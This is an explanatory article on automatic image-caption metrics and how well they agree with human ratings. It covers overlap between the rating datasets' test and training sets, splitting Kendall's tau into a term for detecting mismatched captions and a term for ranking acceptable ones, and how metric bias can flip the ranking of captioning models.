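# Human-aligned caption metrics: can they rank models, and what happens when models are trained on them

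## How captions are scored and what makes a metric human-aligned

Image captioning means writing a sentence that describes a picture. Captioning programs describe photographs for blind people and help robots explain what they are doing, and general-purpose vision-language models can now caption images too. Developers need to know whether a new version of a program describes pictures better than the old one. Asking people takes time and money, so developers mostly rely on a caption metric, an automatic procedure that scores a caption or picks the better of two. A metric is human-aligned if someone has shown that its results agree with human judgments on some test set.

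Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog in mid-air on a beach, its jaws closing on a red frisbee. A person has described it as "a brown dog catches a red frisbee on the beach". A description like this, with which a metric compares the caption being scored, is a reference caption. Three programs now caption the same photograph:

- the good caption: "a dog leaps for a red frisbee by the sea"
- the vague caption: "a dog outside"
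- the wrong caption: "a brown cat catches a red frisbee on the beach"

Most people would probably rank them in that order, since a caption that says little usually bothers them less than one that gets the animal wrong. This ranking is hard for a program that compares sentences to reproduce, because the wrong caption differs from the reference by a single word, while the good one differs by half its length.

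*Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing metrics into four families: word overlap, image-text similarity, metrics learned from human ratings, and large models prompted to judge captions.

### Word overlap

The oldest metrics count the words and phrases that a caption shares with the references, without using the image. Several were first developed for machine translation or text summarisation. BLEU, a translation metric from 2002, calculates the share of the caption's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in a reference, for each n from one to four. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the caption is too short.

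For the dog on the beach, the wrong caption scores higher than the good one. Nine of the wrong caption's ten words occur in the reference, as do seven of its nine two-word runs, five of its eight three-word runs and four of its seven four-word runs. The geometric mean of these fractions is 0.71. The good caption shares six of its ten words with the reference, two of its nine two-word runs, one of its eight three-word runs ("a red frisbee") and none of its four-word runs. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so the good caption scores 0, as does the vague one. In practice developers pool the counts over thousands of captions and use several references per image, which removes most of the zeros, but a caption that copies the reference's phrasing around a false noun still has an advantage.

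METEOR, also from translation, is more lenient because it matches words in the candidate and reference by stem, synonym and paraphrase as well as exact form. It lowers the score when the matched words are scattered. ROUGE comes from summarisation and measures how much of the reference appears in the candidate.

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed a metric specifically for image descriptions. It scores a caption by consensus, meaning how closely the caption resembles what most people write about the picture. CIDEr weights each n-gram by how often it occurs in the caption and how rare it is across the captions of all the other images, so "on the" counts for almost nothing and "frisbee" counts for a lot. It represents each sentence as a vector of these weights, measures how close the caption's vector is in direction to each reference's vector, and averages the results over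 the references and over n-gram lengths from one to four. The weighting is a sensible fix, but it does little to penalize the wrong caption in the frisbee example, which keeps all the rare words except "dog".

*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) abandons n-grams, which can match even when captions describe different scenes. In its example, two real captions, one of a girl on a tennis court and one of a giraffe in a field, share the five-word run "standing on top of a" but nothing of substance. SPICE instead parses each sentence into a scene graph of objects, their attributes and the relations between them, then splits the graph into small propositions. Splitting the reference for the beach photograph by hand gives seven: there is a dog; there is a frisbee; there is a beach; the dog is brown; the frisbee is red; the dog catches the frisbee; the dog is on the beach. The SPICE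 score is an F-score, which combines the share of the caption's propositions found in the reference with the share of the reference's propositions found in the caption. It gives no partial credit for a relation with one wrong member.

The good caption has six propositions, of which three match, and scores 2 × 3 / (6 + 7) = 0.46. The wrong caption has seven, but swapping the dog for a cat makes four of them fail to match, so it scores 2 × 3 / (7 + 7) = 0.43. The vague caption has one proposition, which is true, and scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 7) = 0.25. SPICE therefore ranks the good caption only slightly above the wrong one, and the wrong one well above the vague one.

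### Image-text similarity

Reference captions are expensive to collect, and they leave things out. A person can judge a caption without them, using only the caption and the image. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced a metric that uses the same two inputs. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web.

CLIP turns a picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that stands for its content. It turns a sentence into a list of the same length, 512 numbers in the version Hessel and colleagues used. One can think of each list as an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions. Training adjusts the network so that the arrow for a picture and the arrow for its own caption point in nearly the same direction, while arrows for mismatched pairs point apart. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures the match: 1 means the same direction,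 0 means no relation. For a caption embedding c and an image embedding v, the score is

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The factor of 2.5 only rescales the scores to span roughly 0 to 1, since Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine and rarely saw one above about 0.4. A cosine of 0.30 becomes a score of 0.75. A model's score is the average over its captions. If references exist, a variant called RefCLIPScore takes the harmonic mean of the caption's CLIPScore and its highest similarity to any reference.

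The FOIL dataset tests whether a metric can detect a wrong noun, using true captions and copies that swap one noun for a plausible false one. On 32,000 test images, Hessel and colleagues found that CLIPScore rated the true caption above the false one 87.2 percent of the time. With one reference caption, BLEU did so 66.5 percent of the time and CIDEr 82.5 percent. With four references, CIDEr reached 90.6 percent, beating CLIPScore even though CIDEr compares only words and CLIPScore uses the image. CLIPScore probably misses some errors because CLIP learned to match a whole image to a whole text, and a single wrong noun changes the direction of the caption's vector only a little.

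CLIP's training data are another weakness, because much of the text attached to images on the web doesn't describe them carefully. In *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training*, Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues (2024) therefore trained CLIP further on cleaner captions, adding machine-generated images and captions as extra matching pairs. Their metric, PAC-S++, otherwise compares vectors much as CLIPScore does.

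### Metrics learned from human ratings

A learned metric is a network that its designers train to predict caption ratings they have collected from people, whereas CLIP's training did not involve grading captions.

*Polos* (Wada, Kaneda and colleagues, 2024) starts from embeddings, or lists of numbers, for the image, the caption and each reference. For each comparison, such as caption with reference, a small network receives both embeddings along with their absolute difference and product at each position. It combines these inputs into a score between 0 and 1. Polos computes one score per reference and keeps the highest. Training reduces the squared difference between that score and the human rating. Polos can therefore learn which positions in the embeddings matter for predicting human ratings, whereas CLIPScore reduces the comparison to a single cosine.

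Keeping only the highest result can undervalue a good caption. Matsuda, Wada and Sugiura (2024), in *DENEB*, give the example of a picture of a person and a dog. If one reference mentions only the person and the other only the dog, "a person walking a dog" matches neither well, although it is the best of the three captions. DENEB feeds all references into the network together. Hirano, Wada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings*, later built Pearl, which learns the comparison operations instead of fixing them as difference and product. Pearl averages a score from the image and a score from the best-matching reference, or uses the image score alone when there are no references.

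Matsuda and colleagues give examples of how these metrics score captions like the three above, with human ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For a picture of traffic signs on a post, a model's caption described a man sitting on a stop sign. People gave it 0, Polos 0.392 and DENEB 0.023, so DENEB came close to the human rating for a caption with an invented man. For a picture of a small cat on a wooden railing beside an arrangement in a vase, the caption was "a cat on a fence". People gave it 0.25 because it lacked detail, while DENEB gave it 0.691 and Polos 0.703. The papers on Polos, DENEB and Pearl all report trouble with captions that lack detail. This suggests that these metrics would score "a dog outside" too high.

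### Vision-language judges

The newest approach is to prompt a large model to score the caption. The prompt explains the task and supplies the caption with the image or the references, and the developer reads a number from the reply. CLAIR, the earliest of these metrics, gives a language model only the caption and the references, so it compares text with text. FLEUR uses LLaVA, an open model that takes images as input, and needs no reference. It also smooths the score to separate captions that would otherwise tie. If the model puts 70 percent of its probability on the digit 4 and 30 percent on 5, the smoothed score is 4.3. EXPERT produces a score and then a short explanation under the headings of fluency, relevance and descriptiveness. Rigel fine-tunes a vision-language model on human ratings, which makes it both a learned metric and a judge.

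Language-model judges are slow to run. Hirano and colleagues timed the scoring of three standard test sets on one consumer graphics card, and the judges FLEUR and CLAIR took 3.7 and 8.3 hours, compared with 0.043 hours for Pearl. They also cite research showing that language models favour text they generated themselves, which could bias a judge's scores. Even so, when Zhang and colleagues re-ranked 33 metrics, judges with no training on caption ratings came first on the three most recent test sets, and a fine-tuned judge came first on the three older ones.

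### Asking people

Every claim of alignment rests on a collection of human verdicts, and there are two main ways to gather them.

One way to collect human judgments is to have people rate each caption on a scale. For Polaris, the dataset used to train Polos, Wada and colleagues had 550 crowdworkers rate how appropriate each caption was for its image on a five-point scale, considering fluency, relevance and descriptiveness. They excluded raters who answered implausibly fast or always gave the same score, and rescaled the remaining 131,020 ratings to run from 0 to 1. The captions came from ten models, some of them old, so that quality would vary. Nebula (805 annotators, 32,978 images) was used to train DENEB, and Spica (2,360 annotators, 333,397 ratings) to train Pearl. The three datasets overlap in ways that complicate comparisons between the metrics.

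A caption's rating depends on the instructions given to raters. The older Flickr8k-Expert collection uses a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 means the caption describes the image without any errors. An accurate but vague caption such as "A dog outside" could earn a 4 on that scale, but a Polaris rater considering descriptiveness should mark it down.

The other way to collect human judgments is to show people two captions and ask which is better. People don't have to decide what a score of 4 means, but their choices don't show how much better the winner is, or whether both captions are poor. Wada and colleagues also argue that ranking two captions may have little meaning if one describes the dog and the other the beach. The standard collection of this kind, Pascal-50S, has 4,000 pairs of captions with 48 human choices for each pair. A metric's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the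 higher score to the majority's choice, and guessing would get 50 percent. When people wrote both captions, CLIPScore reaches 99.3 percent if one of them is wrong for the picture, but 56.5 percent if both are correct.

How well a metric agrees with people also depends on what the annotators were asked. Pascal-50S annotators saw a reference sentence but not the picture, and chose the caption more similar to that sentence, which is close to what a word-overlap metric computes. Hessel and colleagues found a stronger example with news photographs, where annotators saw the image but chose whichever of two captions was closer to the published one. METEOR agreed with the majority 93 percent of the time and CLIPScore only 65 percent, partly because news captions name people and events that nobody could verify from the picture. A metric that is human-aligned on literal descriptions of holiday photographs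 can therefore be close to useless on news captions.

### Kendall's tau

With ratings in hand, the usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of captions that people scored differently and checks whether the metric puts them in the same order (a concordant pair) or in the opposite order (a discordant pair). In the simplest version, with C concordant and D discordant pairs,

tau = (C − D) / (number of all pairs)

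A value of 1 means perfect agreement in order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means a complete reversal. This can be calculated by hand with four captions: the three from the beach example and "a dog plays with a frisbee", which is accurate but plain. The new caption has three propositions, two of which match the reference, so its SPICE score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 7) = 0.40. The human ratings below are invented, and the other columns come from the calculations above.

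| Caption | People | SPICE | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog leaps for a red frisbee by the sea | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0 |
| a dog plays with a frisbee | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0 |
| a dog outside | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| a brown cat catches a red frisbee on the beach | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

Four captions make six pairs. SPICE ranks the three true captions in the correct order and the leaping dog above the cat, which makes four concordant pairs. It also ranks the cat above the playing dog and the vague caption, which makes two discordant pairs, so its tau is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. BLEU ties the three true captions, and those pairs count neither way. It ranks the cat above all three, so its tau is (0 − 3) / 6 = −0.5.

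Real collections have many ties because thousands of captions share five possible ratings, so papers use variants of tau that correct for ties. The most common in captioning, tau-c, is 2(C − D) divided by n²(m − 1)/m, where n is the number of captions and m is the number of distinct human scores. For SPICE in the table, this is 4/12, again 0.33. Papers usually report tau multiplied by 100, so a score of 45 means a tau of 0.45. If there were no ties, a metric with that score would order about 72 of every 100 pairs as people do.

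### What researchers use, and how well it agrees with people

Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*, reviewed 314 papers on English image captioning from 15 major venues and found 71 different automatic metrics. Five have dominated published work since 2015, although newer metrics have become more common in recent years. The five are BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE, all of which compare text with text. Human evaluation has become rarer. Only 94 of the papers used it, and of those, just 19 reported statistical significance and 6 reported how well annotators agreed.

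Berger and colleagues then tested 20 widely used metrics against collections of human ratings. The table gives some of their results, multiplied by 100. The first three columns show Kendall's tau-c. The last shows the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on the THumB collection. THumB's annotators scored precision and recall separately.

| Metric | Flickr8k-Expert | Composite | Polaris | THumB |
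|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (up to 4 words) | 30.8 | 30.6 | 46.2 | 10.4 |
| ROUGE | 32.3 | 32.5 | 46.2 | 18.7 |
| METEOR | 41.8 | 39.0 | 51.2 | 18.5 |
| CIDEr | 43.9 | 37.5 | 52.1 | 22.4 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 40.4 | 50.9 | 21.0 |
| CLIPScore | 51.4 | 53.8 | 51.5 | 31.9 |
| Polos | 56.4 | 58.0 | 57.8 | 43.4 |

The five dominant metrics, which most published comparisons use, correlate weakly with human ratings. All five trail CLIPScore on three of the four collections, and on the fourth, Polaris, only CIDEr is slightly ahead of it. Polos has an advantage on Polaris because it was trained on part of that collection. A weighted combination of nine metrics did better than any single one, reaching 58.5 on Flickr8k-Expert, but this is still well below the correlation of about 73 that Wada and colleagues report among human judges on Flickr8k.

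### Three uses of one number

All the correlations in that table concern single captions. Developers use metrics to score individual captions, to rank captioning models by their average scores, and to train models by rewarding them for captions that score high. The same formula can serve all three uses, but evidence that a metric is good for one does not by itself show that it is good for another.

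CIDEr and SPICE agree with human judgments about equally well on single captions, with Kendall correlations one point apart on Flickr8k-Expert, but they differ widely when ranking models. Anderson and colleagues also compared them on the entries to a 2015 captioning competition, fifteen models plus a set of human captions, where people had judged how often each entry's captions were at least as good as a person's. The correlation with those judgments was 0.88 for SPICE and 0.43 for CIDEr. A difference that large could not have been predicted from the caption-level figures, although sixteen entries are few and the competition figures are Pearson correlations, not Kendall.

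Metrics are checked against human ratings of captions that people and existing models wrote. A model trained on a metric learns to produce captions that score high, and the rated collection may hold very few like them, so the ratings provide less evidence about training. Anderson and colleagues warned in 2016 that a caption generator could score well on SPICE by including the right objects, attributes and relations while neglecting grammar. Sarto and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on CLIPScore often leads to overlong, repetitive captions, although CLIPScore correlates better with human ratings than CIDEr does on most collections. They recommend their own PAC-S++ for both evaluating captions and training models, and they ran separate experiments for each.

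## What a correlation with human ratings shows

Polos has a tau of 57.8 on Polaris (tau is usually multiplied by 100). A developer reads that figure as a forecast of how well Polos will score captions that nobody has rated yet. The forecast is sound only if the test captions were new to Polos and ranking them takes the same ability as the developer's own task. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues checked both conditions for Polaris, Nebula and Spica, the three large collections of ratings on which learned metrics depend.

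### Test captions in other collections' training data

Each collection has a training set for fitting a metric and a separate test set. For *RIGEL*, Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned their judge on Spica, the collection behind Pearl. The collections are related, since Matsuda and colleagues built Nebula by extending Polaris to about three times as many images. Nobody had checked whether test captions from one collection appeared in another's training set.

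File names differ between the collections, so Zhang and colleagues matched images by computing a hash of each one's decoded pixels, a short code that in practice is the same only for identical pictures. They counted a test entry as duplicated if a training set contained both its image and the exact wording of its caption. The table gives the duplicated share of each test set.

| Training set | Metrics trained on it | Polaris test | Nebula test | Spica test |
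|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | Polos | 0 | 24.4% | 43.3% |
| Nebula | DENEB | 50.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Spica | Pearl, Rigel | 68.4% | 0.1% | 2.2% |

A looser search that also accepted re-saved photographs and captions differing by a few characters raised the four large shares by less than one percentage point. The older Flickr8k collections share nothing with any of the training sets, and Composite shares one caption.

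Of the captions that the Polaris test set shares with Spica's training set, 96.7 percent have exactly the same mean rating in both. One caption's eight ratings even appear in the same order in both sets, and the Nebula training set stores their average. Training a metric on Spica therefore exposes it to the human ratings for much of the Polaris test set.

The 68.4 percent figure is a share of ratings. The share of captions is only 32 percent, because Polaris stores each rating as a separate entry and the captions it shares with Spica are those that several people rated. The larger figure matters more here because researchers compute tau over the ratings.

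The Spica and Nebula test sets contain largely the same judgments in two formats. Spica's test set contains 3,287 of Nebula's 3,298 test captions, so a metric that does well on both has not passed two independent tests.

### Retraining the metrics without the duplicates

If a metric scores lower after training on a collection with the duplicates removed, memorised answers need not be the reason, because a metric trained on less data may simply be worse. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences, which for Pearl works as follows:

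1. Train one copy of Pearl on the released Spica training set and another on a version without any caption that occurs in a test set. This removes 13.7 percent of the entries.
2. Divide the Polaris test set into groups, including the duplicated entries and the entries whose image is not in Spica's training set at all.
3. Within each group, subtract the second copy's tau from the first copy's. The result is what the released training set gained.
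4. Subtract the gain on unseen images from the gain on duplicated entries.

A general loss of quality lowers tau in both groups and cancels out in the last step. The effect of memorised answers remains, because they help only on the duplicated entries.

Over the whole Polaris test set, Pearl scored 61.3 when trained with the duplicates and 57.6 when trained without them. Including them raised the score by 6.4 points on duplicated entries and 1.2 on unseen images, a difference of 5.2 (95 percent interval 4.1 to 6.4). As a control, Zhang and colleagues trained another copy after removing the same number of similar entries instead of the duplicates. It kept the whole advantage on duplicated entries and had almost none on unseen images, so the amount of data doesn't explain the result.

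The lead of the copies trained with the duplicates also grew with more training. On the duplicated entries, it rose from 2.5 points after one pass through the training data to 10.4 points after five, though by then only one training run of each kind was still going. All the copies stayed within half a point of each other on the rest of the test set, which, together with the growing lead, is strong evidence of memorisation.

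DENEB gained 0.9 points on duplicated entries and 0.6 on unseen images, and the interval for the difference includes zero. Its training set contains the same answers, but it benefited much less, partly because Spica stores a duplicated caption once per rating, 6.4 times on average, while Nebula stores it once. The kind of model also matters. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained several simpler models and compared copies trained with and without a given caption. A three-layer neural network gained 8.4 points on the Polaris test from Spica's duplicates and 3.2 from Nebula's, while a linear model gained about 2 from either.

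Rigel's designers released the model but not its training code, so Zhang and colleagues could only compare it with a judge that had no training on ratings. Rigel led by 2.2 points on duplicated entries and 1.7 on unseen images, and the difference between these leads is not significant. However, this indirect method detects only about half of Pearl's known inflation, so duplicates could still account for a few of Rigel's points.

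Zhang and colleagues "do not claim that published results are wrong." In the papers that introduced Polos, DENEB, Pearl and Rigel, the new metric's own training set contains at most 0.1 percent of any test set reported, and the published scores could be reproduced. The problem arises when older metrics serve as baselines. Polos is a baseline on the Nebula test set, but a quarter of that set is in its training data. Koyama and colleagues report scores there of 55.0 for Polos, 55.1 for DENEB and 55.4 for Pearl. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the Polos architecture, the duplicates raised its score on that test by 1.7 points. If the published Polos score is inflated by a similar amount, DENEB and Pearl improved on Polos by more than their own papers report. This is only a possibility, because Zhang and colleagues found no significant inflation in the released copy of Polos.

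Metrics trained on several collections at once are more likely to have test data in their training sets. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained their judge, *EXPERT*, on Polaris and Nebula together. They noticed that the collections shared captions and merged the duplicates, then reported results on both test sets, believing there was "no overlap with the training data". Zhang and colleagues found half of the Polaris test set and a quarter of the Nebula test set in EXPERT's training files. They did not retrain EXPERT, so it is unknown how much the overlap inflated its results, if at all.

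### Detecting mismatches and ranking the rest

Even on captions that are new to a metric, tau mixes two abilities. A metric needs to recognise captions that don't belong to the picture, but deciding which of two acceptable captions is better is a different task. About a quarter of the entries in the three recent test sets have the lowest possible rating, as do 58 percent of those in Flickr8k-Expert, and most of these captions plainly don't belong to the picture.

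Zhang and colleagues showed that tau is exactly the sum of a term for each task. Suppose a test set has n captions, of which n_L have the lowest rating and n_A have a higher one. Two captions with the lowest rating are tied, so that pair doesn't count. There are n_L × n_A pairs with one caption from each group. Let AUC be the probability that the metric gives the higher score to the better-rated caption in such a pair, counting a tie as one half. Concordant minus discordant pairs of this kind then come to n_L × n_A × (2 AUC − 1). All remaining pairs consist of two captions above the lowest rating, with C_A concordant and D_A discordant. Putting both parts into the formula for tau-c gives

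tau-c = 2 n_L n_A (2 AUC − 1) / K + 2 (C_A − D_A) / K, where K = n²(m − 1)/m

and m is again the number of distinct human ratings. The first fraction is the detection term and the second is the ranking term.

A small example shows how well a metric can correlate with human ratings just by detecting captions that don't fit the picture. The table has eight captions for the photograph of the dog on the beach, with invented ratings and two invented metrics. The "mismatch detector" gives 1 to captions that fit the picture and 0 to the rest. The "quality ranker" orders the fitting captions perfectly but places the two mismatches in the middle.

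| Caption | People | Mismatch detector | Quality ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog leaps for a red frisbee by the sea | 1.00 | 1 | 0.9 |
| a brown dog catches a frisbee in mid-air | 1.00 | 1 | 0.8 |
| a dog plays with a frisbee | 0.75 | 1 | 0.7 |
| a dog jumps on a beach | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a dog outside | 0.50 | 1 | 0.4 |
| an animal on some sand | 0.50 | 1 | 0.3 |
| a plate of pasta | 0.00 | 0 | 0.6 |
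| two buses at a stop | 0.00 | 0 | 0.6 |

With eight captions and four distinct ratings, K is 64 × 3/4 = 48. The mismatch detector has an AUC of 1, so its detection term is 2 × 2 × 6 / 48 = 0.50. Its ranking term is 0 because it ties all six fitting captions. The quality ranker scores each mismatch above three fitting captions and below the other three, so its AUC is 0.5 and its detection term is 0. It correctly orders all 12 pairs of fitting captions with different ratings, so its ranking term is 2 × 12 / 48 = 0.50. Both metrics get a tau of 0.50, even though the mismatch detector gives "a dog outside" the same score as the best caption in the table.

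On real test sets, detecting the worst captions can raise a metric's score even more. On Flickr8k-Expert, a metric would score about 51 if it separated the lowest-rated captions from the rest as well as Rigel does but ordered the rest at random. That is about the same as CLIPScore and well above CIDEr's 43.9.

Detection accounts for most of the best metric's tau on each test set: 70 percent on Polaris, 73 percent on Spica, 68 percent on Nebula and 86 percent on Flickr8k-Expert. On the three recent sets, nearly all metrics outside the word-overlap family detect equally well, with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.98. When Zhang and colleagues excluded the lowest-rated captions, the same metrics' tau ranged from 17 to 34. The overall tau therefore hides most of the remaining difference between these metrics.

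Separating the terms can also reverse the order of two metrics. On all three recent test sets, CLIPScore beats the single-word version of BLEU overall, but BLEU is ahead among captions rated above the minimum. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reference captions help BLEU detect small differences in quality, while CLIP was trained to separate matching from non-matching text. For a developer whose models rarely describe the wrong picture, the ranking term matters most, and CLIPScore is weak on it.

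### Ranking 33 metrics again

Zhang and colleagues turned these findings into a protocol with five rules:

- Rank a learned metric only if its training data contain nothing from the test set, retraining it where necessary.
- Report tau for all captions and for those above the lowest rating.
- Test metrics in pairs on the same randomly redrawn sets of images, and correct for the number of comparisons.
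- Average at least three training runs and state how the final version was chosen.
- Show how well people do on the same captions.

Zhang and colleagues applied the protocol to 33 metrics, including three open vision-language models used as zero-shot judges, with no training on caption ratings. Each judge rated captions from 0 to 9, with or without references. The researchers also added a minimal baseline, a ridge regression. It computes a weighted sum of numbers derived from embeddings, and its weights are fitted with a penalty that keeps them small. The embeddings came mainly from SigLIP, a newer model of the same type as CLIP.

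The table shows tau over all captions, with the rank in brackets. Polos, DENEB and Pearl are averages of three retrained copies.

| Metric | Polaris | Spica | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 judge, with references | 60.5 (1) | 63.1 (1) | 55.9 (1) | 55.4 (17) |
| Ridge regression on SigLIP | 59.5 (4) | 61.8 (4) | 54.7 (4) | 58.1 (5) |
| Polos | 58.9 (7) | 60.6 (10) | 52.6 (12) | 54.7 (20) |
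| DENEB | 58.3 (10) | 61.5 (7) | 54.0 (7) | 56.3 (12) |
| Pearl | 57.6 (12) | 61.0 (9) | 54.3 (6) | 58.5 (3) |
| Rigel | not ranked | not ranked | not ranked | 59.9 (1) |

When given references, the three zero-shot judges took the top three places on each recent test set. Pearl came twelfth on Polaris, but the copy trained with duplicates would have come first in 99.8 percent of the redrawn test sets.

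The ridge regression scored higher than the learned metrics Polos, DENEB and Pearl on all three recent test sets, although many of the gaps are too small to be reliable. Across six test sets, it was significantly better in 8 of 18 comparisons and significantly worse in one. Part of its advantage comes from SigLIP. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the same regression to the CLIP features that Polos uses, its scores on the recent test sets were not reliably different from those of Polos. Much of a learned metric's score on these tests seems to come from its embeddings, and rather little from the network built on top of them.

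The judges did less well on Flickr8k-Expert, which has many mismatches that they detected less sharply than Rigel did. Their scores also depend on how they are used. InternVL3.5 sometimes begins with a block of reasoning, and skipping that block changed its tau on Flickr8k-Expert by 2.4 to 3.0 points. The judges' original training data may also have included some of the photographs and reference captions, but it is much less likely to have included the ratings.

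A judge can catch an error that learned and similarity metrics miss. One fluent caption mentioned two women where the picture showed a woman and a man. Those metrics placed it near the top, while the judge placed it low, as people did. On other captions with one wrong detail, the judge did no better than the other metrics, and it underrated a correct caption because of a misspelt word.

Small differences between metrics in published tables are weak evidence that one metric is better than another. The eight best metrics form 28 pairs, and the paired tests could separate 12 of them on Polaris, 10 on Spica and one on Nebula. Hirano and colleagues reported Pearl 0.3 points ahead of DENEB on Nebula, a gap far too small for that test set to confirm. The learned metrics are easier to separate on the older collections, where Pearl consistently ranks first, DENEB second and Polos third.

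### Other kinds of image and longer captions

Polaris, Nebula, Spica and the older collections consist of photographs with short captions. *DISCODE* (Inoue, Goto and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCEval, a benchmark that tests whether metrics agree with people on other material. It has 1,000 images of each of six kinds. Four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the captions, and three people chose the better of two captions for each image. If they couldn't agree, Inoue and colleagues replaced the image. The table gives the percentage of these choices that each metric matched. Guessing would match 50%.

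| Metric | Photos | Paintings | Sketches | Quick drawings | Clip art | Infographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 66.7 | 64.5 | 68.7 | 62.8 | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| CLIPScore | 79.2 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 75.4 | 73.9 | 66.7 |
| PAC-S | 80.7 | 71.1 | 69.7 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 58.7 |
| Polos | 81.3 | 75.0 | 77.6 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| FLEUR | 84.7 | 83.6 | 80.4 | 45.6 | 79.9 | 86.0 |
| FLEUR, larger model | 86.9 | 84.3 | 83.1 | 76.3 | 82.0 | 82.3 |
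| DISCODE | 87.8 | 85.2 | 83.9 | 78.5 | 83.5 | 82.8 |

PAC-S, the predecessor of PAC-S++, beats CLIPScore by 1.5 points on photographs but trails it by 6.9 on paintings, so someone who tested only on photographs would choose the worse metric for paintings. Inoue and colleagues attribute the declines of PAC-S and Polos to fine-tuning on photographs. This explanation fits PAC-S, but Polos drops about as much as CLIPScore from photographs to infographics, and CLIPScore was not fine-tuned that way.

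FLEUR does worse than guessing on quick drawings. The same method reaches 76.3% accuracy with a larger model, so the original model probably caused the failure. DISCODE uses the larger model and adjusts its score probabilities towards a bell curve, because such models often put too much probability on a score of 0. It beats FLEUR with the same model by about one percentage point on average. All these accuracies would probably be lower on the close calls that Inoue and colleagues discarded.

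Caption length also matters. Captions from the models in Spica average about nine words, while current vision-language models can write whole paragraphs. *VELA* (Matsuda, Wada and colleagues, 2025) collected human ratings of machine captions that average 101 words. Each caption received separate ratings for descriptiveness, relevance (whether its content is correct) and fluency. In one of the two test sets, tau with the descriptiveness ratings was 28.5 for Polos, 24.5 for CLIPScore, 10.3 for DENEB and −7.0 for CIDEr. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens (word pieces), so metrics based on it can miss the end of a long caption.

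### When a metric "outperforms" people

VELA is a learned metric for these long captions, and Matsuda and colleagues describe its performance as superhuman. They recruited six participants, three for each test set, and used tau to measure how well each person's ratings agreed with the average rating from at least three crowdworkers. They compared the participants' mean tau with VELA's.

| | Descriptiveness | Relevance | Fluency |
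|---|---|---|---|
| VELA, test set A | 56.4 | 40.0 | 57.4 |
| People, test set A | 56.1 | 46.6 | 24.5 |
| VELA, test set B | 54.0 | 52.3 | 39.0 |
| People, test set B | 48.9 | 52.6 | 24.4 |

The comparison sets one person's opinion against an average, which puts the person at a disadvantage. Suppose half of the variation in each person's ratings reflects an opinion that everyone shares, and half is personal taste or carelessness. One person's ratings would then have a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with the average of three other people's. A metric that followed the shared opinion perfectly would reach 0.87. A mediocre metric, with a correlation of 0.75 to the shared opinion, would reach 0.65 and so appear to outperform the person.

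VELA also learned from about 12,000 samples rated by crowdworkers, so it could pick up how they used the scale, while the participants had no such practice. GPT-4o, also not trained on these ratings, scored 20.9 on fluency in test set A without references and 35.4 with them, much closer to the participants' scores than to VELA's. VELA's large lead on fluency may therefore come mostly from predicting how these particular crowdworkers rate. Matsuda and colleagues suggest that VELA could replace people in judging fluency, but the participants' low scores could equally mean that people don't agree on what fluency is.

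The evidence is also weak. The two test sets have 294 and 324 samples, and the human figures in the paper's text differ from those in its table. For relevance in test set A, the table gives 46.6 and the text gives 41.0.

A similar experiment on short captions had the opposite result. Hirano and colleagues asked four people to rate 330 captions from the Nebula test set without references. The raters' average tau was 63.0, against 53.0 for Pearl without references on the full test set. The raters' lead may come partly from spotting mismatched captions. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-rated captions and compared each rating with the average of the other ratings for the same caption. By that measure, 22 of 31 metrics did significantly worse than people on Polaris, while the three zero-shot judges with references did significantly better. The judges' lead has the same explanation as VELA's,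 since a metric that tracks average opinion can predict a rating better than a few other people's ratings do.

Relevance is the aspect on which VELA did not beat people in either test set. It covers invented objects, wrong colours and wrong positions, which anyone can check against the picture.

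## From judging captions to ranking models

To compare two captioning models, a developer averages a metric's scores over many captions. Averaging removes much of the error that lowers agreement with human judgments on single captions, so a metric with a mediocre tau can still rank models well. But if the metric makes the same error on many of one model's captions, averaging doesn't remove it, and the ranking can be wrong even when tau is excellent.

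Suppose people would give two models average scores of 0.60 and 0.58, and each model writes 3,000 captions. Metric A's scores scatter around the human scores with a standard deviation of 0.30, but they are too high as often as too low. Metric B's scores scatter by only 0.10, but on average they are 0.04 too high for the weaker model.

Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of captions. For metric A it is 0.30 / √3000 = 0.0055 per model, and 0.0077 for the difference between the two models. The true gap of 0.02 is 2.6 times that, so A puts the models in the right order about 99.5 percent of the time. Metric B's random error is only 0.0026 for the difference, but the gap it measures is 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02, and the weaker model comes out ahead practically every time. If the errors on different captions are independent,

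P(correct order) = Φ((true gap − bias) / (σ√(2/n)))

Here bias is how much more the metric overrates the weaker model than the stronger one, σ is the random error per caption, n is the number of captions per model, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z.

| Captions per model | Metric A correct | Metric B correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 33% |
| 100 | 68% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 93% | almost never |
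| 3,000 | 99.5% | almost never |

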